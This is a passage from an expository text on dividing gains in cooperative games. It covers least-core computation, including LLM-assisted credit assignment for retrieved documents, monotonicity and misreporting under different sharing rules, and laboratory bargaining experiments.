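Random sampling used 8,192 calls per game and reached an excess of about 0.64 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.48 on the new questions. Constraint generation with random search did about as well, reaching 0.64 and 0.47. It needed a median of about 2,200 calls on BrowseComp-Plus and reduced calls by a similar share on the new questions. When the language model suggested which coalitions might be underpaid, the median fell to between 64 and 145 calls, but the excess varied from 0.51 to 0.80 depending on the version and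 the collection.

With 10 documents, the researchers could check every coalition. In one typical game, constraint generation reached the best possible excess of 0.5 within 30 to 60 calls, while random sampling took about 1,000. Asking the model directly for the payments gave an excess of 0.82. When the model suggested both the starting list and the later additions, more than 90% of the games came within 0.01 of the best value in under 100 calls.

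These excesses are large mainly because the documents duplicate one another. If k separate sets of documents can each answer the question, a reward of 1 is divided among them, so at least one set gets no more than 1/k and ε* is at least 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two sets and 0.67 for three. No algorithm can remove this part of the excess, so it is more useful to compare an algorithm's excess with the lowest possible value than with zero.

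The researchers also tried the egalitarian selector, which picks the allocation with the smallest sum of squares. Without it, constraint generation guided by the model gave credit to only 12% to 25% of the documents and left out up to 47% of the gold ones, while random sampling gave credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents. With the selector, constraint generation gave credit to roughly twice as many documents, including more of the gold ones but also more irrelevant ones. In the games shown, the selector raised the excess by at most about 0.07.

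The spread is wider partly because, when an answer needs two evidence documents, a solver may assign all their credit to one of them, while the egalitarian selector divides it equally.

This saves calls, but 2,200 is still a lot for dividing the credit for one answer. Even 100 is far more than most answers take to produce. An operator might reserve the calculation for answers that earn a lot, or use the model's own estimate when little is at stake.

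### Games whose structure helps

When every worth is 0 or 1 and adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, as in an ideal version of the document games, only the minimal winning coalitions matter, meaning those that would lose if any member left. Every larger winning coalition contains one of them and gets at least as much. If the list in step 2 is missing some minimal winning coalitions, an exact search finds a new one in each round, so the number of searches is at most one more than the number missing. That number can be large, since a majority vote among 21 people has 352,716 minimal winning coalitions.

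In an energy community, no electricity can be shared without the aggregator, the company that manages the exchanges. *Least cores in energy community games* (published in 2025) uses this to derive a formula for ε* when the core is non-empty:

−ε* = min (v(N) − v(S)) / (k_S + 1),

where S runs over every coalition that contains the aggregator, except N, and k_S is the number of players missing from S. The left side is the safety margin, the amount by which every coalition can receive more than its worth.

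To see why the formula holds, let m be the margin. Players can earn nothing without the aggregator, so each player outside S must receive at least m. S must receive at least v(S) + m. Their total cannot exceed v(N), so m is at most the fraction in the formula. Paying every user exactly m and giving the rest to the aggregator achieves this limit.

Suppose two producers can supply 10 and 90 units, two consumers can use 86 and 14, and each unit shared is worth 1. Together with the aggregator, they earn 100. Without the first producer, the others earn 90, and the fraction is (100 − 90)/2 = 5. Without the first producer and the second consumer, the others earn 86, and the fraction is (100 − 86)/3, or about 4.67. No other coalition gives a smaller fraction, so the margin is 4.67. Paying each user 4.67 leaves the aggregator with 81.33. The first producer and the second consumer receive 4.67 in every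 least-core allocation, but the group can pay the other two users more and the aggregator less.

The formula replaces the linear program but still requires the worths of many coalitions. With 20 users, calculating them directly means solving more than a million optimisation problems. For communities without admission fees, the same paper gives bounds on the margin that require only the total and the worths of coalitions missing one user, which means solving 21 problems. In the example, the bounds are 2 and 5.

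Admission fees can empty the core, because a user's fee may exceed the earnings they add to the community. Let g be the largest amount by which any coalition with the aggregator earns more than the whole community. Then ε* is at least g/2 and less than g. Suppose one producer can already meet the only consumer's demand for 6 units, and a second producer joins at a fee of 2. The community's earnings fall from 6 to 4, so g = 2, and here ε* = 1.

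In *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026), players own pipes that can each carry one unit, anyone may use the public pipes, and a coalition earns the amount it can send from a source to a destination. We can find the worst coalition by charging each private pipe the payment its owner receives, crediting each delivered unit with 1, and finding the flow with the largest net gain, which is a standard problem with fast solutions. For example, if three private pipes lead from the source to a junction and two public pipes lead from there to the destination, all three owners can send 2 units, but so can any two of them, so the core is empty. If each owner gets 2/3, every unit sent gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so the best flow of 2 units gains 2/3, which is the least-core value.

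The paper also describes the whole least core using a number of conditions proportional to the number of pipes, and shows how to compute the nucleolus in polynomial time. An earlier algorithm for the nucleolus worked only when the core was non-empty. The equal capacities matter because other researchers have proved that computing the nucleolus is NP-hard when pipes can have any capacity.

In *Matroid Packing Games*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) obtain similar results for games in which a coalition earns 1 for each complete set it can assemble without using any player twice. If the players own the links of a communication network, a complete set is a group of links that connects every node without forming a loop. The results apply to any matroid, a structure in which all complete sets have the same size and, if a member is removed from one complete set, some member of any other can replace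 it. They can test whether the core is empty and find the nucleolus in either case, both in polynomial time.

When the core is empty, their method again uses part-time schedules. In a triangular network, any two of the three links connect all the nodes, but three links are not enough for two complete sets. This is the game in which any two of three players can take a prize of 1. The best schedule uses each pair of links half the time and earns 1.5. The matching payments are 0.5 per link, and scaling them down to the available total of 1 gives the least core, a third for each player. In larger networks, the number of complete sets can grow exponentially, but a fast algorithm finds the best schedule without listing them.

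## How the rules respond to changed, misestimated and misreported values

A group often agrees on a rule before it has reliable figures. The total may turn out higher or lower than planned, someone may misjudge what a coalition could earn, and players who supply figures may skew them in their own favour. The least core depends on the worths of all the smaller coalitions, so each of these problems can change how much each player receives.

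### When the total changes

A rule is monotonic in the total if no player's payment falls when v(N) rises and every other worth stays the same. Young and colleagues regard this requirement as elementary, because partners in a project usually decide how to share its cost before they know what it will be, and by the time they find out, they have given up their alternatives. A player who would receive less if the group earned more also has a reason to limit what the group earns.

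If the players in the four-player game earn 13 together instead of 12, the best part-time schedule still earns 15, so the core is still empty. Under the per-member measure, the players start from payments that would satisfy every coalition, such as (3, 2, 5, 5), and share the shortfall equally. Those payments depend only on the smaller coalitions, so the higher total only reduces the shortfall, from 3 to 2. This lowers δ* from 0.75 to 0.5 and gives each player 0.25 more. With n players, each extra unit of v(N) gives each player 1/n more as long as the core stays empty.

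Under the total measure, ε* falls from 2 to (15 − 13)/1.5, or about 1.33. Players 3 and 4 get 4.33 each, and players 1 and 2 share the remaining 4.33.

| Rule | v(N) = 12 | v(N) = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Least core, closest to equal shares | (2, 2, 4, 4) | (2.33, 2, 4.33, 4.33) |
| Least core, closest to marginal contributions | (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4) | (2.67, 1.67, 4.33, 4.33) |
| Nucleolus | (3, 1, 4, 4) | (3.33, 1, 4.33, 4.33) |
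| Per-member least core, either reference | (2.25, 1.25, 4.25, 4.25) | (2.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5) |
| Shapley value | (2.92, 1.25, 4.58, 3.25) | (3.17, 1.5, 4.83, 3.5) |

Nobody loses here, although player 2 gets none of the extra money under the nucleolus or the equal-shares selector. In larger games a player can lose. Nimrod Megiddo found an example with nine players in 1974, which Britvin and Tarashnina, in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*, reproduce. Twelve coalitions matter in this game:

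- {1, 2, 3}, {7, 8, 9} and the six pairs that join player 1, 2 or 3 with player 4 or 5 are worth 6 each.
- {4, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 3, 6, 7}, {1, 2, 3, 6, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 6, 9} are worth 9 each.

When the total is 12, the least core is the single allocation (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1), at which all twelve coalitions have an excess of 3. When the total is 13, ε* is 8/3. The twelve coalitions together determine ε*, so each must receive exactly 1/3 more than before. Players 1, 2 and 3 form one of these coalitions, and each gets 1/9 more. Player 4 forms a pair with each of them, and each pair must also receive 1/3 more, so player 4 gets 2/9 more, as does player 5. Players 4 and 5 together get 4/9 more, but {4, 5, 6} must get only 3/9 more, so player 6's payment falls by 1/9, from 2 to about 1.89.

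Player 6 continues to lose as the total grows. The core stays empty until the group earns 21, when player 6 gets only 1. Since the least core is a single point throughout, every selector, including the nucleolus, gives the same result. The nucleolus can also fail this test when the core is nonempty. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, cite Toru Hokari's proof that it can fail with only four players in convex games, which always have a nonempty core.

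In the Swedish water project, Young and colleagues find that when costs overrun by 4 million kronor, the nucleolus cuts Kävlinge's bill from 5.00 to 4.51 million and raises Helsingborg's from 12.06 to 13.25 million. The per-member version adds about 0.67 million to every bill. The proportional version reduces every unit's savings by about 16%, so Ängelholm, which saves little, pays 0.25 million more, and Kävlinge, which saves the most, pays 1.20 million more.

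In the 1980 version of their study, the researchers also object to equal increases, because a tiny participant who adds nothing to any coalition would pay as much towards an overrun as much larger ones. They therefore prefer the proportional version. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that a rule can be monotonic in the total, which the nucleolus is not, and still select from the core whenever there is one, give nothing to players who add nothing, treat interchangeable players alike and never pay anyone less than they could earn alone.

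Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010), in *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, use a four-player game to argue that monotonicity in the total is an unappealing requirement in some economic settings. It is easiest to defend when the total changes because of luck or a cost overrun unrelated to any particular player.

### When one coalition's worth changes

Coalitional monotonicity is a stricter test that concerns the smaller coalitions. It requires that no member of S get less when v(S) rises and every other worth stays the same. For example, if two workshops find a better way to work together, neither should end up with less because of it.

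With four or more players, no rule that always selects from a non-empty core can pass this test. H. Peyton Young proved this for five or more players in 1985. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (Housman and Clark, 1998) extended the result to four players and showed that infinitely many such rules pass with three.

Izquierdo and Rafels's proof is short enough to follow with numbers. Players 1 and 2 each need a partner from players 3 and 4. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} earn 3, the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3} earn 2, every trio earns 3, and all four players together earn 6. Paying each player 1.5 is one of several stable divisions.

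If the worth of {1, 2, 3} rises from 3 to 6, these three players can earn the whole total without player 4, so player 4 gets nothing in the core. Because player 4 gets nothing, player 2 must get at least the 3 that {2, 4} can earn, and player 1 must get at least the 2 that {1, 4} can earn. That leaves at most 1 for player 3. A coalitionally monotonic rule therefore cannot have given player 3 more than 1 before the change.

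The same argument works for the other trios. Raising the value of {1, 2, 4} to 6 shows that player 4 had at most 1, and raising {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} shows the same for players 1 and 2, respectively. The four payments in the original game would then add up to at most 4, but the players have 6 to divide. Therefore, no coalitionally monotonic rule can stay within the core.

The theorem applies to the least core, the nucleolus and their per-member and proportional versions, whichever reference a group uses to choose among tied allocations. Izquierdo and Rafels also show that returning a set of allocations instead of a single one does not avoid the problem. The Shapley value does avoid it, because a rise in v(S) can only increase what the members of S add. In the example, it gives everyone 1.5 before {1, 2, 3} improves and (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 0.75) after. Player 3 gains, but {1, 2, 3} could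 now gain 0.75 by leaving, and players 2 and 4 could gain 0.5.

A stable rule may give player 3 a reason to block an improvement in the trio's work, while the Shapley value may give the improved trio a reason to leave. Michael Maschler, one of the originators of the least core, concluded that anyone who considers monotonicity essential should sometimes discard the core and should not recommend the nucleolus. That advice suits a firm whose divisions cannot leave but can decide how hard to work together. Stability matters more in a voluntary association, whose members can leave.

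### When an estimate is wrong

The group usually knows v(N), because it has earned the money or can observe the saving. It has to estimate what smaller coalitions would have earned. Let v̂ be the estimated worths and ε̂ the least-core value calculated from them. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* gives a limit on the error:

|ε* − ε̂| ≤ max Σλ_S |v(S) − v̂(S)|,

where the maximum is over all balanced distributions. A balanced distribution is a way of drawing one coalition at random so that every player has the same chance of being in it. The weights λ_S are now probabilities and add up to 1.

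The limit follows from the dual of the least-core program. Each such distribution gives a lower bound on ε, equal to the average worth of the coalition drawn minus v(N) times the chance that any given player belongs to it. Errors in the worths change each bound by at most their average size under that distribution. Since ε* is the highest of these bounds, it cannot move by more than the largest of these averages.

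An error in the worth of a single coalition S can thus move ε* by at most half the size of the error. If S is drawn with probability λ_S, every player outside it must also appear with at least that probability, and can do so only when S is not drawn. So λ_S is at most 1 − λ_S, and therefore at most one half. Suppose the four players estimate the worth of {3, 4} at 11 instead of 10. The estimated least-core value is then 2.33 instead of 2, an error of one third. Players 3 and 4 together get 8.67 instead of 8, and each of the trios {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} could really gain 2.33 by leaving.

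The same paper also bounds the harm from using the wrong allocation. If no estimate is off by more than δ, an allocation from the estimated least core leaves no coalition with a true excess above ε* + 2δ. One δ accounts for the error in ε̂ and the other for the error in the coalition's own worth.

These limits are reassuring when every estimate is slightly wrong, but less so when worths are either 0 or 1, as when a language model judges whether a set of web pages can answer a question. Each wrong judgment is then an error of 1, and a very small share of wrong judgments can make the allocation much worse.

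The paper's example divides an even number of players into two halves, A and B. A coalition's true value is 1 if it contains all of A and 0 otherwise. The estimate also gives 1 to any coalition that contains all of B. With 20 players, the estimate is wrong for only 1,023 of more than a million coalitions, or about one in a thousand. With 40 players, the share falls to about one in a million.

The true game has a stable division, which pays the whole 1 to the members of A, so ε* = 0. A and B have no members in common, and in the estimated game each seems able to earn 1. One of them must receive at most 1/2, so ε̂ = 1/2. Every allocation in the estimated least core pays 1/2 to B, whose members add nothing, and A could gain 1/2 by leaving.

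Misjudging only a few coalitions can change ε* substantially, because a balanced distribution can concentrate on those coalitions. Drawing A or B with probability 1/2 each is balanced, and puts half of its weight on a misjudged coalition. Other balanced distributions put more weight on misjudged coalitions, up to 10/11 with 20 players, so the theorem allows a larger change in ε* than the 1/2 that occurs.

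Checking B again would hardly help. If the group corrected only that judgment, B together with any one member of A would still seem able to earn 1, and ε̂ would fall only to about 0.47. Only about one random check in a thousand would find an error.

The Shapley value does no better in this example. It should pay 0.1 to each of the ten members of A, but with the estimated worths it pays 0.05 to all 20 players, so half the money again goes to B. The Shapley value is less sensitive to isolated errors because it averages over many coalitions. If B were the only misjudged coalition, each player's Shapley value would change by less than one millionth. The least core would still pay B half the money, because it minimizes the largest excess, which can depend on a single misjudged coalition.

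That also makes exaggeration profitable if coalitions report their own worths. When players 3 and 4 claim that they could earn 11 instead of 10, they gain 0.67 under the least core and 0.75 under the per-member version. Under the Shapley value they would gain only 0.17.

### Why marginal contributions reward honest reports

In some groups, the players are the only source of information. An electricity area, for example, may be the only one that knows how much it would benefit from a joint plan. It has a reason to understate that benefit if it expects to pay more for reporting a larger one.

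The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments familiar from auctions remove this reason for any player acting alone. The organiser asks all the players what each possible plan is worth to them, chooses the plan with the highest reported total, and again makes each player's gain equal their marginal contribution. A player's true gain is then

own true value + value reported by the others − the best total the others could reach alone.

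The last term does not depend on the player's own report. The report affects only the choice of plan, and the organiser chooses the plan that maximises the player's reported value plus the others' reported values. An honest report therefore makes the organiser maximise what the player wants to maximise. In the earlier auction, the bidder who valued licence A at 8 would pay 6 whether they bid 7, 8 or 9, and could lose the licence only by bidding too low.

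The drawback is that marginal contributions rarely add up to the total, as in the four-player game and the electricity example. In an auction, payments don't have to add up to a fixed total because the seller receives whatever the winners pay, but a group whose members pay one another has no outsider to absorb the difference.

Changing the payments cannot always fix this. *A market-based approach for enabling inter-area reserve exchange* (Karaca, Delikaraoglou and Kamgarpour, 2021) gives an example with two areas and one power line. Opening the line is worth 1 or 0 to area 1 and 0 or −1 to area 2. The best total is 1 if the areas report 1 and 0 respectively, and 0 otherwise. To keep reports honest, each area must receive the best total minus a deduction that depends only on the other area's report. For the money to balance, the two deductions must add up to the best total.

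Let p and q be the deductions from area 2 when area 1 reports 1 and 0, and let r and s be the deductions from area 1 when area 2 reports 0 and −1. The four possible pairs of reports require

p + r = 1, p + s = 0, q + s = 0, q + r = 0.

Adding the first and third equations gives p + q + r + s = 1, but adding the second and fourth gives p + q + r + s = 0, so no deductions can meet all four conditions.

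### Payments for European transmission capacity

The 2019 study of electricity reserves avoided this problem by assuming that operators did not act strategically. Its central plan needed private information about each region, such as generators' bids and forecasts. In 2021, Karaca and colleagues proposed a market in which the operators bid instead. Each operator reports how its area's costs would change if a given share of the capacity on its cross-border lines were set aside for reserves. The areas at both ends of a line must agree to any change in its share.

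The organiser chooses the plan with the highest reported value and divides the reported gains according to the least core. If several least-core divisions exist, it chooses the one that minimises the largest difference between any area's gain and its marginal contribution. Using marginal contributions as the reference helps to keep reports honest, as it does in auctions.

Two properties hold exactly. The payments add up to zero, and no area loses by taking part, as measured by its own bid. Stability is only approximate, because some coalition may be able to gain ε* by leaving. Honesty is also approximate, but there is a limit on what an area can gain by lying while the other bids stay the same:

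1. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, no false bid earns an area more than an honest one.
2. Under the least core, an area's gain is at most ε* higher than under those payments for the same bids, since the other areas must receive at least what they could earn without it, minus ε*.
3. A false bid can therefore earn an area at most its honest Vickrey–Clarke–Groves gain plus ε̄, where ε̄ is the highest value of ε* under any bids the rules allow.

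Subtracting what the area would gain from an honest bid under the least core gives the most it could win by lying.

The researchers tested the rule on a small example with three connected areas. The best plan sets aside 40% of the capacity between areas 1 and 2 and 20% of that between areas 1 and 3. The plan is worth about €1.10, and the core is empty.

| Result in euros | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Least core |
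|---|---|---|
| Gain of area 1 | 0.343 | 0.468 |
| Gain of area 2 | 0.279 | 0.404 |
| Gain of area 3 | 0.105 | 0.230 |
| Money left with the organiser | 0.373 | 0 |
| What areas 1 and 2 could gain by leaving | 0.374 | 0.124 |
| Joint gain of areas 1 and 2 if both multiply their bids by five | 1.679 | 0.996 |

The researchers estimated ε̄ at 0.159 from randomly drawn valuations. Area 1 could then gain at most 0.159 + 0.343 − 0.468, or about €0.034, by lying, which is 7% of its honest gain. The limit is also about €0.034 for the other two areas, though for area 3 this is 15% of its honest gain. Other valuations might produce a value above this estimate of ε̄, which would raise the limits.

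Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments discourage lying by one area but not by two together. In the last row of the table, areas 1 and 2 exaggerate their bids and raise their joint gain by €1.057 under those payments, compared with €0.124 under the least core. Karaca and colleagues prove that, under the least core, a group that coordinates its bids can get at most ε̄ more than it would as a single bidder under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments.

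This example supports using the least core when accounts must balance and areas might collude. It does not test how the organiser should choose among several least-core divisions, because with three areas and an empty core, the least core is a single point.

### Which rule does best on each test

The per-member and proportional versions handle a changing total better than the least core or the nucleolus, and the proportional version shares an overrun more sensibly when members differ greatly in what they save. The Shapley value also passes the test for a changing total, and it is the best of the contribution-based rules when a single coalition's worth changes or a few estimates are badly wrong. Equal division also passes both monotonicity tests and is unaffected by errors about smaller coalitions, but only because it ignores those coalitions.

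Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments are best for getting honest reports from individual players if an outsider can absorb the surplus or deficit. If the money must balance, the least core with marginal contributions as its reference has the strongest guarantees of the rules considered here. In other settings, the least core protects the group against departures, but this makes it sensitive to the values of a few coalitions. That drawback is smallest when the group can check what those coalitions could really earn.

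## How people divide gains in experiments without a stable split

An arbitrator can impose a least-core allocation, but people who bargain for themselves may divide the money differently or leave someone out. In experiments, researchers tell the players what every coalition is worth, let them bargain, and pay them according to the deals they make. They can then check whether the grand coalition forms, whether its members choose a division close to a least-core allocation, and whether the coalitions with the largest excess are the ones that break away.

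### Electing someone to divide the money

Nagel, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*, had groups of three elect one member to divide the money, and the others could not refuse the division. John Nash had proposed the procedure in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008) and tried it on simulated players, who formed the grand coalition.

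The experiment used ten games in which players A, B and C earn 120 together and nothing alone. The core is empty when the worths of the three pairs add up to more than 240, which happens in five of the games. Equal shares are always 40 each, and the other rules give these allocations:

| Game | Worth of {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | ε* | Least core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 100, 90 | 23.3 | (53.3, 43.3, 23.3) | (46.7, 41.7, 31.7) |
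| 2 | 120, 100, 70 | 16.7 | (66.7, 36.7, 16.7) | (53.3, 38.3, 28.3) |
| 3 | 120, 100, 50 | 10 | (80, 30, 10) | (60, 35, 25) |
| 4 | 120, 100, 30 | 3.3 | (93.3, 23.3, 3.3) | (66.7, 31.7, 21.7) |
| 5 | 100, 90, 70 | 6.7 | (56.7, 36.7, 26.7) | (48.3, 38.3, 33.3) |

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining Experiment*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) report that nearly all of these groups formed the grand coalition, and that more than half of the groups that formed it split the money equally. In game 3, A and B can gain 40 by leaving an equal split, compared with 25 under the Shapley value and 10 in the least core.

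The equal splits come from all ten games, including those with a core, so they do not show how often people split equally when no division was stable. The procedure also made equal splits safer than they would be elsewhere. Once the elected player had divided the money, A and B could not leave and could only vote differently in the next round. The same three people kept the same roles throughout, so anyone who took too much risked being punished later.

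### Free bargaining over the same games

Shinoda and Funaki used the same ten games but let the players bargain freely. They recruited 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo for 12 sessions. At any time, a player could propose a coalition and a division of its worth, and the whole group could see the offer. A deal became final when every member of the proposed coalition accepted it. A group that reached no deal within five minutes earned nothing. Roles changed every round, and in most sessions the groups did too.

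Each game was played by 120 groups. The table shows what happened in the five games without a core.

| Game | All three agreed | Of these, split equally | {A, B} formed | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 15 | 62 | 39 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 73 | 35 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 | 74 | 35 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 75 | 31 |
| 5 | 26 | 6 | 51 | 43 |

The grand coalition formed in only 14% of cases, compared with 48% in the five games with a core. But in games 1 to 4, A and B can earn the full 120 without C, so they lose nothing by leaving C out. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers had some of the students play two more games without a core, in which the pairs earned 100, 90 and 60 or 100, 80 and 70. Groups now lost at least 20 points if they left anyone out, but only 5 of 40 formed the grand coalition.

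The least-core value in both extra games is 3.3 points. Each point was worth 3 yen, so at the least-core allocation no pair could have gained more than 10 yen, or about seven US cents, by leaving. The students could have come very close to a stable division, but 35 of the 40 groups left someone out.

Across the ten original games, the grand coalition generally formed more often when ε* was lower. It formed in 26% of groups in game 6, where ε* is zero, and in 91% in game 10, where ε* is −25. The pattern is less clear among the games without a core. Game 1 has the highest ε*, but its groups formed the grand coalition more often than those in games 2, 3 or 4. Half of the students played game 1 first, and equal three-way splits were most common early in the experiment, before players had noticed how much their bargaining positions differed.

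Letting players chat raised the chance of a three-way deal by about 14 percentage points, and also keeping the groups together raised it by roughly 16 more. Keeping the groups together without chat had no clear effect. Nagel and colleagues kept their groups together but did not let them chat, so Shinoda and Funaki attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the election procedure.

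A more structured procedure does not always help, though. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) compared freer bargaining with fixed procedures that should, in theory, lead to the grand coalition and, on average, to the Shapley value. The grand coalition formed more often when people could keep adjusting their offers or demands. Under the fixed procedures, the division depended heavily on who happened to move first, and players could reject a division that treated them badly. The study's illustrative game, which is very similar to the games people played, has a core, so the failures in this experiment were not caused by the lack of a stable division.

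### How close the payments came to the least core

When all three players agreed in games 1 to 5, they split the money equally in 42 of 82 cases. Shinoda and Funaki do not count how many of the other divisions were near the least core, but their results set an upper limit on that number. They report how many deals were in the equal-division core, Selten's set of allocations that no coalition can upset by offering its members an equal split.

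In games 2 to 5, the least-core allocation passes Selten's test, but only 22 three-way deals in those games did. In game 1, it fails the test and is not an equal split, which was true of only four deals. So at most 26 of the 82 deals can have matched the least core, even after rounding to whole points. By the same reasoning, at most 16 can have matched the Shapley value.

The true number for the least core is probably lower than 22, because 16 of the 22 deals that passed were in game 5, where a division such as (50, 50, 20) also passes. Across all ten games, A and B received the same amount, and C less, in 115 of the 367 three-way deals. A got more than B, and B more than C, in only 73, though both the least core and the Shapley value require this order in the games without a core. The students seem to have recognised that C was weak without treating A as stronger than B.

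Gemp and colleagues mention behavioural studies in which the core predicted people's divisions better than the Shapley value did. The Waseda results give the core some support in games where it exists, since 65% of three-way deals in games 6 to 10 were in it. But much of that 65% comes from game 10, the only one of these games whose core includes the equal split. All 109 three-way deals in that game were in the core, and 69 of them were equal splits. In games 6 to 9, only 76 of 176 three-way deals, or 43%, were in the core.

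Selten's work had already pointed to equal splits. He reanalysed earlier experiments in 1972, and in 1987 he proposed limits on payoffs based on equal splits of the total and of what each pair earns. According to Shinoda and Funaki, these limits fitted the results of a three-player experiment that Murnighan and Roth published in 1977. Other researchers cite that experiment, along with a 1981 study by Michener and Potter, as support for the Shapley value or the nucleolus, so its results may not distinguish well between the theories.

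At Waseda, deals between A and B passed Selten's test most often, at 95%. Only about half of the deals between A and C passed in the games where passing was possible. The students were therefore not simply following Selten's rule, although equal splits clearly influenced what they proposed.

### When every rule recommends equal shares

In a symmetric game, the least core, the nucleolus, the Shapley value and equal shares all give the same division, so players have no reason to argue over which rule to use. In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) tested such a game with 108 participants. Three players could earn 300 points together, any pair could earn 260, and a player alone earned nothing. Under every rule each player gets 100, but any pair could gain 60 between them by excluding the third player.

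A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition and a division. If anyone in the proposed coalition refused, another player made a proposal. Participants played 20 rounds and changed groups after each one.

Pairs formed in 78% of cases, even though a pair had 40 fewer points to divide than all three players together. Equal splits were the most common division, so the members of a pair usually got 130 each and the third player got nothing. Each player earned an average of just under 90 points per round, about 10 less than if all three had always cooperated. Three-way deals were more common than pairs in the first round, but pairs were more common by the second round and became still more common later.

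In another version of the experiment, each player received an extra 100 points regardless of which coalition formed. The least core adds this to each player's payment, as with the salary in the three-player game, but the share of pairs rose to 95%.

None of the usual measures explains this increase. Under equal shares, a pair gains 60 in total by leaving, or 30 per member, in both versions. As a proportion of what the pair could earn, the gain falls from 23% to 13%, which should have made leaving less attractive. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still receive 100 points. Concern for the excluded player may therefore help hold a group together, but the worths of the coalitions do not include it.

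Players also rejected three-way proposals more often than proposals for pairs. In the first version, they turned down 38% of the three-way proposals that opened a round, compared with 22% of those for pairs. This could be mostly because a three-way deal needs two other people to agree. If each of them refused 22% of the time, at least one would refuse in 39% of cases. In the version with the extra 100 points, 31% of three-way proposals would fail by the same calculation, but 65% did, so players in that version were holding out for a pair.

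In the 2025 journal version of the study, Funaki and colleagues explain the results by adding a cost of bargaining. If bringing in a third person costs at least 40 points in time and effort, the grand coalition is worth no more than a pair. This cost counteracts the least core's charge on players who leave. If members find it tiring to reach a unanimous agreement, the group may therefore need a higher charge for leaving than ε*.

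### Which pair breaks away

If the players in the Waseda experiment began by considering an equal split, {A, B} had the most to gain by leaving, followed by {A, C} and then {B, C}. How often each pair formed followed the same order. In games 2 to 5, 273 groups formed {A, B}, 132 formed {A, C}, and only 12 either formed {B, C} or failed to agree.

This fits the idea that the coalition with the largest excess leaves, but the students may have looked only at earnings, which is a simpler explanation. At an equal split every pair receives the same total, so the pair with the largest excess is also the pair that earns the most. The least-core allocation does not predict which pair will leave, because it gives all three pairs the same excess.

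C could compete with B for a deal with A by accepting a smaller share, and in 242 of the 265 deals between A and C, A received more than half of what {A, B} could earn. B sometimes responded by offering A more. B and C seem to have overlooked the chance to make a deal without A. Of the 27 deals between A and B that failed Selten's test, 24 failed only because B and C would each have earned more by equally splitting what {B, C} could earn.

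Researchers can separate the effect of excess from other influences by using games in which every pair earns the same amount. In *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, 726 people recruited online played in groups of three as transport companies of sizes 4, 3 and 2, and a coalition needed a combined size of at least 5. Any two companies could form a coalition, so all three had equal power, and every pair had the same excess at an equal split.

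In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) found that the players with the most resources are often left out, both in a laboratory and on two online platforms. Excess alone would not explain this, because it would not lead to one company being excluded more than another. Strong players claim more because they think they deserve it, and weak players expect this and approach each other from the start. The players' views about fairness therefore affect which coalition forms, as well as how its members divide the money.

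### Judges and trained players

In two online experiments by d'Eon and Larson, participants with nothing to gain themselves divided rewards among the players in cooperative games. Their choices were very consistent, but they gave much more weight than the Shapley value does to what each player could earn alone. In the Waseda games, every player earns zero alone, so someone who judges mainly by solo earnings has little reason to depart from equal shares. The choice of games may therefore partly explain the equal splits there.

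Inexperience may also partly explain the equal splits. *Coalition Formation by Sophisticated Players*, a 1979 study, tested 20 people with mathematical training who already knew the main theories of how to divide the gains. They each played 16 games, in five groups of four. They divided the money less equally than untrained players did, and the difference was larger in more complex games. A negotiator with expert advisers might therefore rely less on equal splits than a student with five minutes to reach a deal.

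### Testing the least core directly

The main argument for the least core is that it keeps a group together with the smallest fixed cost of leaving. None of these bargaining experiments tests that argument, because players could form pairs at no cost. The many pairs that formed in games without a core are therefore not evidence against the argument.

The players start with no agreement, and the round ends once two of them accept a deal. A pair may therefore last only because the third player cannot make a better offer. So the experiments do not show people leaving an existing group either.

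Game 5 could test the least-core argument directly if any pair that formed had to pay 10 points. No pair could then gain by leaving the least-core allocation, where the largest excess is 6.7. A and B would still gain by leaving the Shapley value, where their excess is 13.3, or an equal split, where it is 20. If the argument describes real behaviour, groups that start from the least-core allocation should stay together more often than groups that start from the Shapley value or an equal split.

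Testing the selectors would require at least four players, since the least core of these three-player games is a single point when the core is empty. It would probably also require higher stakes. At Waseda, the 120 points were worth 360 yen in total, or about $2.50. If the four-player game had the same total, switching the reference from equal shares to marginal contributions would raise player 1's payment from 20 points to 25, a difference of 15 yen.
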